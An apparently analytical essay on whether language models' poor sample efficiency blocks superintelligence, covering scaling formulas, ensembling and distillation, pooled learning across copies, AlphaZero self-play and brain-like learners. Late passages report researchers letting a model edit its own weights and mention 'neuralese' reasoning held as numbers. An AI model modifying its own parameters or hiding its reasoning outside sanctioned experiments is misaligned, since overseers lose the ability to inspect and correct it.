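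A and B cancel out, so the limit is the same for small and huge models. Using twenty times the parameters, rather than infinitely many, reduces the data needed by a factor of about 4.5. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues found faults in the original fit and re-estimated the exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the limit from 8.5 to about 7. Patel rounds the limit to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

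The calculation starts from a model with the best balance of parameters and data, but companies often depart from that balance on purpose. For a model trained on 100 times the optimal number of tokens for its size, the same formula implies that infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 140. The usual rule is 20 tokens per parameter, so the optimum for Patel's 5 trillion parameters would be 100 trillion tokens, and such a model might be balanced, though outsiders don't know the real figures. Even a 140-fold reduction would only shrink a 100,000-fold gap to about 700-fold.

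Extending the formula to infinity also assumes that it holds far outside the experiments behind it, which used models of up to 16 billion parameters that mostly saw each piece of text once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested what happens when text is scarce and models keep growing. They trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text, the same number Patel gives for a person. With standard methods and repeated passes over the text, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, because it memorised its training text at the expense of learning general patterns. The formula can't produce that result, because in it adding parameters always improves performance. The formula describes only one way of training, so it can't rule out a better one.

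### The same data with a better method

Kim and colleagues used about 30 times the usual *weight decay*, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. With this change, larger networks again did better than smaller ones. The researchers also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. Averaging five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large networks, they estimated that this approach could at most match the standard method with 5.17 times as much text. The advantage was about as large in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

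They also gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model extra training in mathematics. Eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single version trained on all 73 billion tokens, with settings from earlier work, scored 39.2%. Much of the improvement came from better settings and repeated passes over the data, which suggests that ordinary practice wastes data when data is plentiful.

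In March 2026 the research group Q Labs announced in *NanoGPT Slowrun* that it had used 100 million tokens to match a standard model trained on a billion. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by borrowing Solomonoff's idea of averaging over many explanations. Its training procedure repeatedly pushes a network of 1.8 billion parameters out of the solution it has reached, lets it settle into another, and saves a copy each time. Later copies learn from both the text and the previous copy's predictions, and a final step sets the weight of each copy's predictions in the average.

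With 256 passes through the text, averaging the predictions of separately trained networks matched a standard model trained on 10 times the data. The new method matched one trained on about 12 times the data, or 12.9 times with 960 passes. On three multiple-choice tests, the average score matched that of a standard model trained on 16 times the data. Q Labs runs the contest that supplies the reference model, so an outside replication would be useful.

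These experiments show that computation can replace a useful amount of data with existing kinds of network, but most of the gap between these systems and people remains. After 960 passes, Mandal and colleagues' best system correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of simple, mostly four-choice school science questions.

Progress on BabyLM has been slower. In the 100-million-word track in 2025, the best new entry scored 58.4 on the language tests, while the previous year's winning design, retrained by the organisers as a baseline, scored 63.0. New entries came out ahead in the 10-million-word track, but only by 58.3 to 57.3. The most popular approach has been to reorder the text from easy to hard, which hasn't consistently helped.

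### Better learners or better data?

Leading AI companies have had little reason to make their systems learn from less data, because for years they had plenty of text and wanted to save computation. Forecasters therefore measure "algorithmic progress" by how much the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen a million-fold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet he finds the two networks rather similar in design.

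Part of the explanation may be that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs grow. Ho describes experiments on the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. At 10^15 arithmetic operations, it needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design, and at 3 × 10^16 it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the saving would exceed 20,000-fold. But the experiments stopped at 10^18, so that figure assumes the trend holds for training runs 100,000 times larger than any tested.

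Ho's other explanation is better data, an argument he credits to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge points out that Qwen3 performs far better than the much older model Llama 2, despite having almost the same design. Qwen3's developers trained it on huge quantities of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Companies' spending fits this explanation, since Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenues of around a billion dollars. Millidge says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing the idea by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

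*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this. The researchers chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained networks with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

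They describe the two gains as mostly independent. If so, using both should save about 44-fold. But they measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over the six years, so the gains may overlap or the measurements may be noisy. They also warn that careful filtering probably matters more for small networks than for large ones, and that much of the design work went into making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect.

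All these figures are savings in computation. They convert roughly into savings in data, because a well-balanced training run increases parameters and tokens about equally, so the number of tokens grows with the square root of the computation. A 3.7-fold saving in computation then means 1.9 times fewer tokens, and a 12-fold saving means about 3.5 times fewer. By this conversion, six years of better recipes nearly halved the text a small model needs to reach a given score. Better text saved more than better recipes did, but it also helped the 2019 recipe.

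## Can a slow learner become superintelligent?

Language models need perhaps 100,000 times as much data as people do, and the best new training methods cut the amount they need by a factor of about ten. Even if nobody ever closes the rest of the gap, four arguments suggest that systems which learn this inefficiently could still far surpass people. The arguments rest on different facts about computers and don't all support the same conclusion.

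### Knowledge that stays learned

In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, OMN's answer to whether limits on learning speed rule out superintelligence is "Definitely not". OMN argues that the slow part of learning, building up abstractions (reusable rules and concepts), happens only once. After that, how many abstractions the system can store and how well it applies them matter much more than how quickly it collected them.

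Some abstractions are useful even for surprisingly different tasks. OMN gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could identify images reasonably well after only slight modification. If knowledge transfers like this, learning should also speed up over time, because a system that already has many abstractions needs to build fewer new ones for each skill.

OMN doubts that anyone could skip the slow start by building the knowledge in by hand. For years, image-recognition programs looked for features that researchers had picked, such as the directions of edges, but networks that learned their own features outperformed them. OMN also suspects that people can't hand-build something smarter than themselves, much as a novelist can't write a character cleverer than the novelist. I find that less convincing, because Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied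 on hand-written chess knowledge and played far better than its programmers.

The argument removes one limit on what a system can learn, but the system's design can still impose another. A commenter pointed out that a network the size of GPT-2 could never match GPT-4, whatever its training data, and OMN agreed that design can set hard limits on learning. Companies can raise those limits by building larger networks. A harder problem is that a system trained to predict human writing learns mostly what people already know. That is enough to know about more subjects than any individual. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2023) judged that GPT-4 probably already did, based on its 86% score on a wide range of exams. But to outdo the best specialists at their own work, a system needs knowledge that no specialist has written down.

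### One training run, many copies

People can't copy what they know into one another, so every new doctor has to go through school and medical training from the start. A trained network is a file. If a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens and runs a million copies of it, the training data per copy comes to

20 trillion ÷ 1 million = 20 million tokens,

which is a tenth of the 200 million tokens that Patel gives for one person by adulthood. The two are level at 100,000 copies. For a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, they are level at a million.

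A million copies is a realistic number, because a company that can afford to train a model usually has the chips to run a great many copies of it. Steinhardt assumes people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 270 million tokens in a year without sleep. He estimates that the computation used to train GPT-3 could have supported about 3,400 years of thinking at that speed. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading or writing one, so the same method gives about 225,000 years for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. If training lasted three months, the same chips could then run about 900,000 copies at once at human speed. The true number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at writing text than at training on it.

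Sharing one training run among many copies is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI training is hopelessly wasteful compared with schooling. But it only lowers the cost per copy, and having more copies doesn't make any one of them more capable. It also doesn't help when data is short, for example if the 20 trillion tokens needed for some skill don't exist.

The saving also depends on how many copies need the same skill. In an essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objects that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides,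 then another for the next small task in the same laboratory.

Suppose learning to read those slides takes 100,000 labelled images (an invented figure). Shared among a million copies, that is a tenth of an image each. If only five copies ever work in that laboratory, it is 20,000 each, and a new technician would surely need fewer. Patel accepts that training once for all copies makes sense for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks people underrate how much of an ordinary job consists of skills specific to one employer.

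### Copies that pool what they learn

Copies of a model could also keep learning while they work and share what they learn. Steinhardt, who credits the idea to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, describes a simple method. Each copy's experience implies small changes to the model's parameters. A central server averages these changes and applies the average to every copy, so each copy learns from the others' experience.

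Steinhardt estimates that a million copies of a model could learn in parallel at human speed. He bases one estimate on the computation available after training and another on the number of people who might use a future chatbot every day, which he puts at 250 million. Together, the copies would gain a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years, which he rounds down to 2,500.

These numbers are large enough to make up for very poor sample efficiency. If each copy needed 100,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing, a million copies together would learn as much in one day as a person does in ten days. That assumes their experiences are all different and all useful, which is optimistic.

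It also assumes that a million days of experience gathered at once are as good as a million days in a row. They aren't always. In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI modelled what happens when a training procedure averages over more examples before each change to the parameters. The number of successive updates needed is roughly

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B),

where B is the number of examples averaged in each update, S_min is the fewest updates that could ever be enough, and B_crit is a constant for the task, called the critical batch size. Say S_min is 1,000 and B_crit is a million. With a million examples per update, the system needs 2,000 updates. With ten million, it needs 1,100, and it uses 5.5 times as much experience in total. No number of copies brings it below 1,000.

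Steinhardt expects little loss from this, because developers already average over batches in the millions. That seems right for a chatbot, which finds out within seconds whether an answer satisfied the user. But a job whose results take a month to appear allows about twelve rounds of learning a year, however many copies do it. OMN's claim that some things can only be learned in order therefore applies to many copies as well as to one.

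*Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview Patel published that November, presents a different version of the idea. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, pictures a superintelligence as an eager, brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor, so deploying it would include a period of trial and error.

Patel suggested that if copies of a model learned every job in the economy at the same time and merged what they had learned, the resulting model would in effect be superintelligent, even if no AI ever improved its own software. Sutskever said that wide deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth, but he didn't go as far as Patel. He expected rival companies' systems to specialise in different areas, such as litigation. Patel objected that a single company could have copies learning all the jobs. Sutskever called the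 argument valid but had a strong intuition that things wouldn't go that way.

Steinhardt's arithmetic is a better argument that a slow learner could become superintelligent than Patel's scenario, which begins with a system that learns as well as a person does.

Both depend on merging the copies successfully, which gets harder as the copies drift apart. Merging is routine when they stay in step. Developers train large models by splitting the data among thousands of chips that hold the same parameters and combining the results at every update. But if the copies spend six months in different jobs, their parameters change in different ways, and adding all those changes to one network could damage some of the new skills or overwrite old ones.

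Patel credits Beren Millidge with another suggestion, that the copies send their experience back to a central model, which trains on all of it in batches. Researchers call this kind of transfer distillation. Mandal and colleagues' networks learned from one another in a similar way, but they had all studied the same text for the same purpose. Neither Steinhardt nor Patel cites an experiment in which copies spent months learning different jobs and a single model then acquired all their skills. In the essay that Grilo reposted, Patel wrote that AI systems still had no robust way to learn such skills on the job.

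He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He guesses that the benefit could follow a power law in the number of copies. If errors were proportional to the number of copies to the power of -0.3 (my figure, for illustration), going from a thousand copies to a million would cut them by a factor of about eight. Sutskever was similarly unsure how much exact copies of himself would add to research, because research benefits from people who think differently.

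### Practice without human data

A system that generates its own experience may not need human data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) but no examples of human play.

For any position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability p for each possible move and a prediction v of the result, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. Before choosing a move, the program uses these guesses to run 800 simulations of how the game might continue. The simulations yield a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result, z. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce

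(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that stops the parameters from growing too large. Reducing the squared term makes the predicted result more accurate. Reducing the rest trains the network to guess at once what previously took 800 simulations to find. The next simulations start from better guesses and so reach better conclusions, and the cycle repeats for millions of games.

| Game | Games played in training | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion program |
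|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

An amateur who plays two games of chess every evening would need about 60,000 years to play 44 million. The nine hours also understate the computation, because 5,000 specialised chips were producing the games. One such chip would have needed about five years.

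Once trained, AlphaZero was far stronger than any human player. Chess programs had been beating the world's best players for two decades, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest of those programs. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* summarises the full evaluation, in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. DeepMind trained the Go version for 13 days for that evaluation, and it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous best Go program.

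AlphaZero also fits OMN's account of stored knowledge. In the 2017 tests it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero needed fewer because its network had slowly learned which moves were worth considering.

However, AlphaZero relied heavily on being given the rules. Silver and colleagues explain that the program used its perfect knowledge of them to work out which position follows each move, when a game is over and who has won. Its practice games were therefore real chess, whereas a system that practises on simulated patients will learn the simulator's mistakes too. The rules also settled the result of each game, so nobody had to grade 44 million of them. And because AlphaZero played against itself, it always had an opponent of its own strength. Hardly any paid work offers exact simulation, automatic grading and an evenly matched opponent.

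*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same learning algorithm and almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. DeepMind acknowledged that AI systems with outstanding skill at a task often fail when the task changes slightly.

Sutskever told Patel that self-play had interested him because it uses computation to train a model without any data. He finds its older form too narrow, since competing agents mostly learn negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thinks a different form has survived in training methods that reward one model for finding mistakes in another's work.

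In 2023 OMN said that the field's big bet on reinforcement learning had failed, and it attributed this to game-playing systems having no general knowledge to build on. The explanation has held up better than the claim of failure, which is now out of date. Reinforcement learning became far more useful once developers applied it to pre-trained models, a possibility OMN had mentioned. In November 2025 Sutskever said, based on Twitter posts, that companies were using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

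### Could existing data be enough?

In May 2026 the AI researcher David Rein made the bolder conjecture on X that an ideal learning algorithm could reach superintelligence with the data people have already collected. Herbie Bradley, whose view on the need for practice is similar to Reed's, replied that this assumes a miracle.

Rein's idea has some merit. People become experts after reading a tiny fraction of the text that models read, though they also get practice and feedback. Some fields, such as chess and mathematics, require very little data in principle.

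Other fields depend on facts that nobody has recorded. An algorithm might make an excellent guess about how a new drug affects the liver, but if the existing evidence fits two answers equally well, somebody has to run the trial. Whether the lack of such facts is an obstacle to superintelligence depends on how many tasks require them, and neither side has counted those tasks.

Rein's conjecture also depends heavily on the word "ideal". Solomonoff's predictor is ideal, but no one can run it. Even if an algorithm good enough for Rein's purposes would run on real computers, knowing that it exists wouldn't tell anyone how to find it. I think Bradley is right that this step needs an argument. The algorithm would also be a very fast learner, so the conjecture doesn't help someone who expects AI to go on learning slowly.

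### Superhuman at what?

The most serious objection is that huge amounts of practice produce uneven skill. Sutskever gives the example of two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both think the second student will have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

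He suspects that test scores hide the problem. Developers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and they are tempted to pick ones that resemble the tests on which they want a new model to do well. The scores then rise faster than the model's usefulness. Patel similarly wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted.

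Mathematics is the best counterexample outside games. A computer can check a formal proof, much as it can score a chess game, so a model can practice without people grading its work. Steinhardt predicted in 2023 that by 2030 a language model would outdo most professional mathematicians at work that can be checked automatically. In AI research, he expected it to run experiments and write them up while people chose the direction and judged the results.

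So far that division looks about right. Chan and colleagues see self-generated practice working in mathematics and coding, where results are easiest to check. Open-ended research has no such easy check, because somebody has to judge whether a question was worth asking and whether a surprising result means anything. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect fast progress, don't forecast a superhuman AI researcher before 2027. Their forecast is weaker evidence than a test would be, but it suggests that superhuman ability at proofs doesn't automatically lead to superhuman ability at research.

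Developers could respond by adding more kinds of practice until few tasks remain. If every cognitive task came with a checker and a supply of examples, this approach would eventually satisfy the definition of superintelligence, however much practice each skill took. But new tasks keep appearing. Patel points out that a worker's tasks differ from a colleague's, and from one day to the next. Someone who gets a new task each day has to learn it within hours.

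However, a slow training process can produce a fast learner. Evolution did, and OMN argues that it had to favour creatures that learn quickly because no animal lives long enough to learn slowly. Training has given language models some of this ability, in the form of in-context learning. If that ability kept improving with further training, the finished system could pick up unfamiliar work quickly, and it would no longer matter that its training was wasteful.

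Sutskever doubts that present methods will get that far. He expects them to keep improving for a while and then "peter out", because he thinks they lack whatever lets people generalise so reliably from so little. He told Patel he had ideas about what is missing, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

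## Could AI research produce a learner that needs far less data?

If training today's networks for longer won't make them fast learners, someone will have to find a better learning method. People are the best evidence that one exists, because they become doctors and engineers without reading trillions of tokens. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply to the data sceptics, calls humans a proof of concept for this reason.

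We can't infer from the brain how long the search will take. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's method, and the people who study it still can't copy it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) points out that researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that simulations based on these theories are only toy models.

The method might also take a lot of computation to run on chips. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks. An eighteen-year childhood at that rate comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations, a quarter of what Google used in 2022 to train PaLM, then its largest language model. Carlsmith's main method gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. At the top of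 that range, a childhood would take over 20 times as much computation as PaLM, an amount leading companies could still provide by 2025. These figures assume software as good as the brain's, which does not yet exist.

Using less data also helps only if it doesn't take too much extra computation. A method that halved the data but multiplied the computation by a thousand would usually be worse than ordinary training.

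Davidson lists four routes to human-level sample efficiency and expects some combination of them to work. He expects a software intelligence explosion to fit many years of this research into one year.

### Getting more out of the same text

The most direct route is a better procedure for training a network from scratch. Mandal and colleagues trained successive copies of their network on the same text, with each new copy learning partly from the previous copy's predictions. The predictions help because the text shows only which word came next, while a trained network also gives probabilities for other words that could have come next. If it gives "tea" 40% and "coffee" 35% after "she poured the", the next copy learns something about how similar the two words are. Without this step, the method lost more than half of its advantage over averaging separately trained networks.

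The computation needed rises steeply as the data savings grow. To match a standard model trained on ten times as much text, the network had to go through its 100 million tokens about 56 times. Counting repeats, it processed 5.6 times as many tokens as the standard model did. Matching a model trained on 12 times the text took 21 times as much processing, and matching one trained on 12.9 times the text took 74 times as much. This version of the method therefore seems close to its limit. With a roughly fixed stock of chips, a software intelligence explosion can't keep reducing the data it needs if each further reduction takes this much more computation.

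The finished system also has to run many copies of the network for each answer. Kim and colleagues partly solved this problem for their own, similar method by training a single network, an eighth of the size of the original group, that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

Some improvements found on small networks also work on large ones. Muon, a procedure for turning a network's errors into changes to its parameters, comes from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The developers of two very large models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, have adopted it. As of April 2026, four recent entries in the contest were credited to AI agents, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR warns that the agents' training data may have included the relevant ideas. The contest rewards speed, so its results are only indirect evidence about saving data.

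Davidson is unsure whether this route alone will reach human level, partly because it isn't clear that training has become much more sample-efficient so far, as Patel also notes.

### Learning without changing the parameters

In-context learning is a more promising starting point, because a model's activations, the temporary numbers its network computes as it reads, change with every word and can carry what the model has just learned. Today a model's parameters mostly hold knowledge and skills. Forethought imagines a system whose parameters instead hold a general procedure for learning, while its activations hold whatever it has learned on the job.

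In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues tested how well language models could translate Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers, when given a grammar book and a word list. On a 100-point measure of overlap with correct translations, the models' best scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

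The materials came to only about a quarter of a million tokens, which is impressively little data, although the model had already been pre-trained on an enormous amount of other text. Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. A learner that depends on examples in this way would struggle with a subject that has few worked examples.

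Davidson thinks that in-context learning will need *neuralese* to reach human level. Current models write notes to themselves in words. A model using neuralese would instead keep a long list of internal "thoughts" as numbers, which could represent ideas that have no words yet. He says this might take a design change as large as the transformer. If so, this route depends on an invention, and the progress of existing models is a poor guide to when that invention will arrive.

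### Making data instead of collecting it

Davidson measures sample efficiency by how much real-world data a system needs to learn a job. A system that could turn one week of real experience into a year of useful practice would be a fast learner by that measure, no matter how much computation the practice took.

He cites EfficientZero, a program from 2021 that learned Atari video games. It learns to predict what each action will lead to, then uses those predictions to plan ahead, much as AlphaZero does with the rules of chess. After two hours of play per game, its average score was 194% of a human tester's. The median was 109%, so very high scores in some games raised the average. An earlier program had needed about 500 times as much play to do as well. But an Atari game is simple enough that two hours of play can show much of what can happen in it.

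A recent result is discouraging for language models. Some researchers have tried having networks practice on artificial data, such as long strings of nested brackets, before they read any text. The hope is that keeping track of brackets prepares a network to keep track of clauses. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier experiment that used grids of changing cells as the practice material, and found that practice improved a standard measure of prediction error by 5.4%. When they changed how they set the networks' random starting values, networks with and without the practice both improved, but the difference between them disappeared.

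They also tested whether a fixed amount of computation was better spent on repeated training on the same text or on artificial practice when only 100 million tokens of text were available. Repeating the text led to better predictions of new text than any kind of practice. Adding practice to the usual training helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. The networks lost what they had learned from the practice once training on text began. Mixing practice in throughout prevented this loss but didn't significantly improve their predictions.

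Stern and colleagues don't conclude that synthetic data is useless, and their test used strings of brackets, which contain no facts about any job. Davidson is more interested in practice material that AI systems write from real data, and a method called Synapse is closer to that. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech invented 41 sets of events for 2030 to 2035, such as a Brazilian World Cup victory, so that they couldn't be in any model's training data. Synapse uses one language model to write news articles, questions and sample answers about the events, then trains another on them. After this training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% with a competing method. The trained models were sometimes worse with exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and an ordinary database search did better on those.

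### New ways to change a network

Davidson's remaining option is to have huge numbers of AI researchers search in parallel for a completely different kind of learning. Transformer also says that improving sample efficiency will probably require new paradigms. A method that nobody has found is hard to assess, but one unusual line of research became public in November 2026.

Ordinary training changes a network through a very long series of small adjustments. A group at MIT instead had GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, inspect a small model's parameters and edit them directly. By changing 0.016% of them, Astra raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* explains that the edit fixed a known bug, so the small model probably had much of the ability already. The edited models were thousands of times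 smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in the article, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had learned from people's earlier, similar experiments.

Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities announced that a model with 27 billion parameters had edited its own parameters. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), they gave it access to its parameters and graded answers to practice problems, with training tools switched off. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4 points, and the third made no significant difference. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The newspaper found no independent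 replication.

The practice problems came from a pool of 3,000, many more than a student would need to learn one technique. So I think the experiment is evidence of a new way to change a network, but not yet evidence of learning from less data.

### Continual learning in late 2026

Each session in the Illinois experiment began with the original parameters, so the gains from one session didn't carry over to the next. A system that learned continually would keep them. In 2025 Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was a huge obstacle to useful AI. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, where each gets one attempt and the next reads a page of notes about what went wrong.

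Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that the notes can be hundreds of thousands of words long and that a model can also build its own tools. He quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who sees no difference in kind between human and AI learning. Greenblatt guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. On this view, AI systems are worse at it because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each result, and both weaknesses can shrink gradually.

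Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described a cruder substitute, in which developers retrain a model on its recent work every week and later every day. A start-up called Trajectory now sells something similar. It collects feedback from a customer's applications and uses that feedback to retrain an openly available model, according to Inc. Russia. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use the service to teach their systems to analyse contracts and value companies. Investors valued the 18-person company at $300 million. The customers and the valuation are evidence of demand, but they don't show how much feedback a model needs before it improves.

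Synapse's developers haven't tested whether it can keep up with real news. To match a good employee, a model would have to learn from a few cases, remember what it learned a year later, and keep its older skills. None of these experiments tested all three together.

### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Davidson argues that if AI researchers found a sample-efficient method by working on code, mathematics and simulated tasks, it would very probably work in a hospital or a factory too. He accepts that trained networks transfer badly, but thinks the algorithms behind them transfer well, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine without training, but could have learned it with the same brain. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also worked for images, sound and robots.

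I think most of these examples show that one algorithm can learn many things if it gets enough data, but he needs one that can learn many things from little data. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer to images. After training on 1.3 million pictures, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size, and it pulled ahead only with much larger collections, of up to 300 million. The transformer could still learn from pictures, but its sample efficiency didn't carry over, because it lacked the convolutional networks' built-in sliding window and had to learn from data what they started with.

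Human learning is a better example for Davidson, because it stayed efficient when people turned to new subjects. The brain evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. Part of the explanation may be that people design schools, tools and jobs to suit human learners. People can learn an accounting system partly because people invented it. But people have also learned the laws of physics, which nobody designed to suit them.

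Davidson adds that AI companies have an advantage over evolution, which selected the brain's learning method only for its effect on survival and reproduction. A company can directly measure how well learning transfers to new tasks and keep changing the algorithm until transfer improves.

### Judging a learner from inside a data centre

Reed doubts that a company could do this without deploying its systems in the world. He argues that researchers need a varied set of real problems to tell which of two continual-learning algorithms is better. Evolution had such a set, but researchers confined to a data centre would have to rely on tests, which can mislead them. His example is SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which AI systems repair real software. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept.

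Davidson proposes developing an algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. For example, a company could refine a method on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and an old government computer system. If it did well on all of those, the step to physical work might be no larger than the ones it had already taken.

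Testing algorithms on a variety of tasks reduces how much luck inflates the best score. Suppose a company compares 1,000 equally good algorithms on one task, and luck typically moves a score by 5 points. The best score will be about 16 points above the average through luck alone. Averaging over ten unrelated tasks cuts this lead to about 5 points, and retesting the winner on new tasks removes it.

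However, adding more digital tasks doesn't fix a weakness they share. A program can grade most of them within minutes, while a manager may wait a year to find out whether an appointment was a good idea. An algorithm selected for learning from quick, clear feedback might do well on a hundred digital tasks and still learn poorly from feedback like the manager's. Davidson's plan allows for a few real-world tasks in the testing, and an AI company always has one real job at hand, AI research itself. Reed's objection therefore has more force against a completely sealed data centre than against the company Davidson describes, though how much force it keeps there depends on how many real-world tasks the company uses.

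One commenter on Forethought's article raised a different difficulty, which is that AI systems might need good sample efficiency before they could do the research that is supposed to produce it. Choosing good experiments takes research taste, and keeping that taste current in a fast-moving field means learning from few results. Davidson expects human researchers to keep doing such work at first, so the difficulty would slow the search without making it impossible.

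### Byrnes's brain-like method

Byrnes expects the better learner to come from a different kind of AI, modelled on how the brain works. He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a brain-like method could get there with very little further research once it began to look relevant. He guesses that this research would take 0 to 30 person-years, and a team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By contrast, he says that the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. His estimate excludes the work needed before the method looks relevant, which he thinks is most of the total.

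Byrnes's main reason is that the brain's method seems fairly simple. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm that starts out random. The whole design has to fit in the genome. He adds that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet the same brain design produced farming, science and rockets.

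He also thinks language models are a misleading guide to how a brain-like system would progress. They reach a high level quickly by imitating human writing, then have trouble going beyond it. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would probably have stopped it earlier, before it could use language or do useful intellectual work. Once it reached human level, more training, more artificial neurons, faster chips and many copies would take it further. He cites children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn and created a new sign language, as evidence that brains don't depend on imitation.

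Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train such a system, using a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of PaLM's training computation is 2.5 × 10^21 operations. A chip performing 10^14 operations a second would need nine or ten months, and 20 of them could finish in about two weeks, roughly the training time he expects. This total is far below Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation a brain does during childhood, so the guess depends on Byrnes's own theories about what the brain computes.

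Byrnes argues that a method for learning from far less data could still be undiscovered, despite its value. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that a hard problem can have a simple solution. His best evidence is the cortex, which works although nobody understands how. The cortex shows that there is something left to discover, but not that progress after the discovery would be quick. Mice have a layered cortex too, so a system could share the basic design and still be a long way from human ability. People much like us also lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, which suggests that accumulated knowledge matters as much as the learning algorithm, though a new AI system could start with our books.

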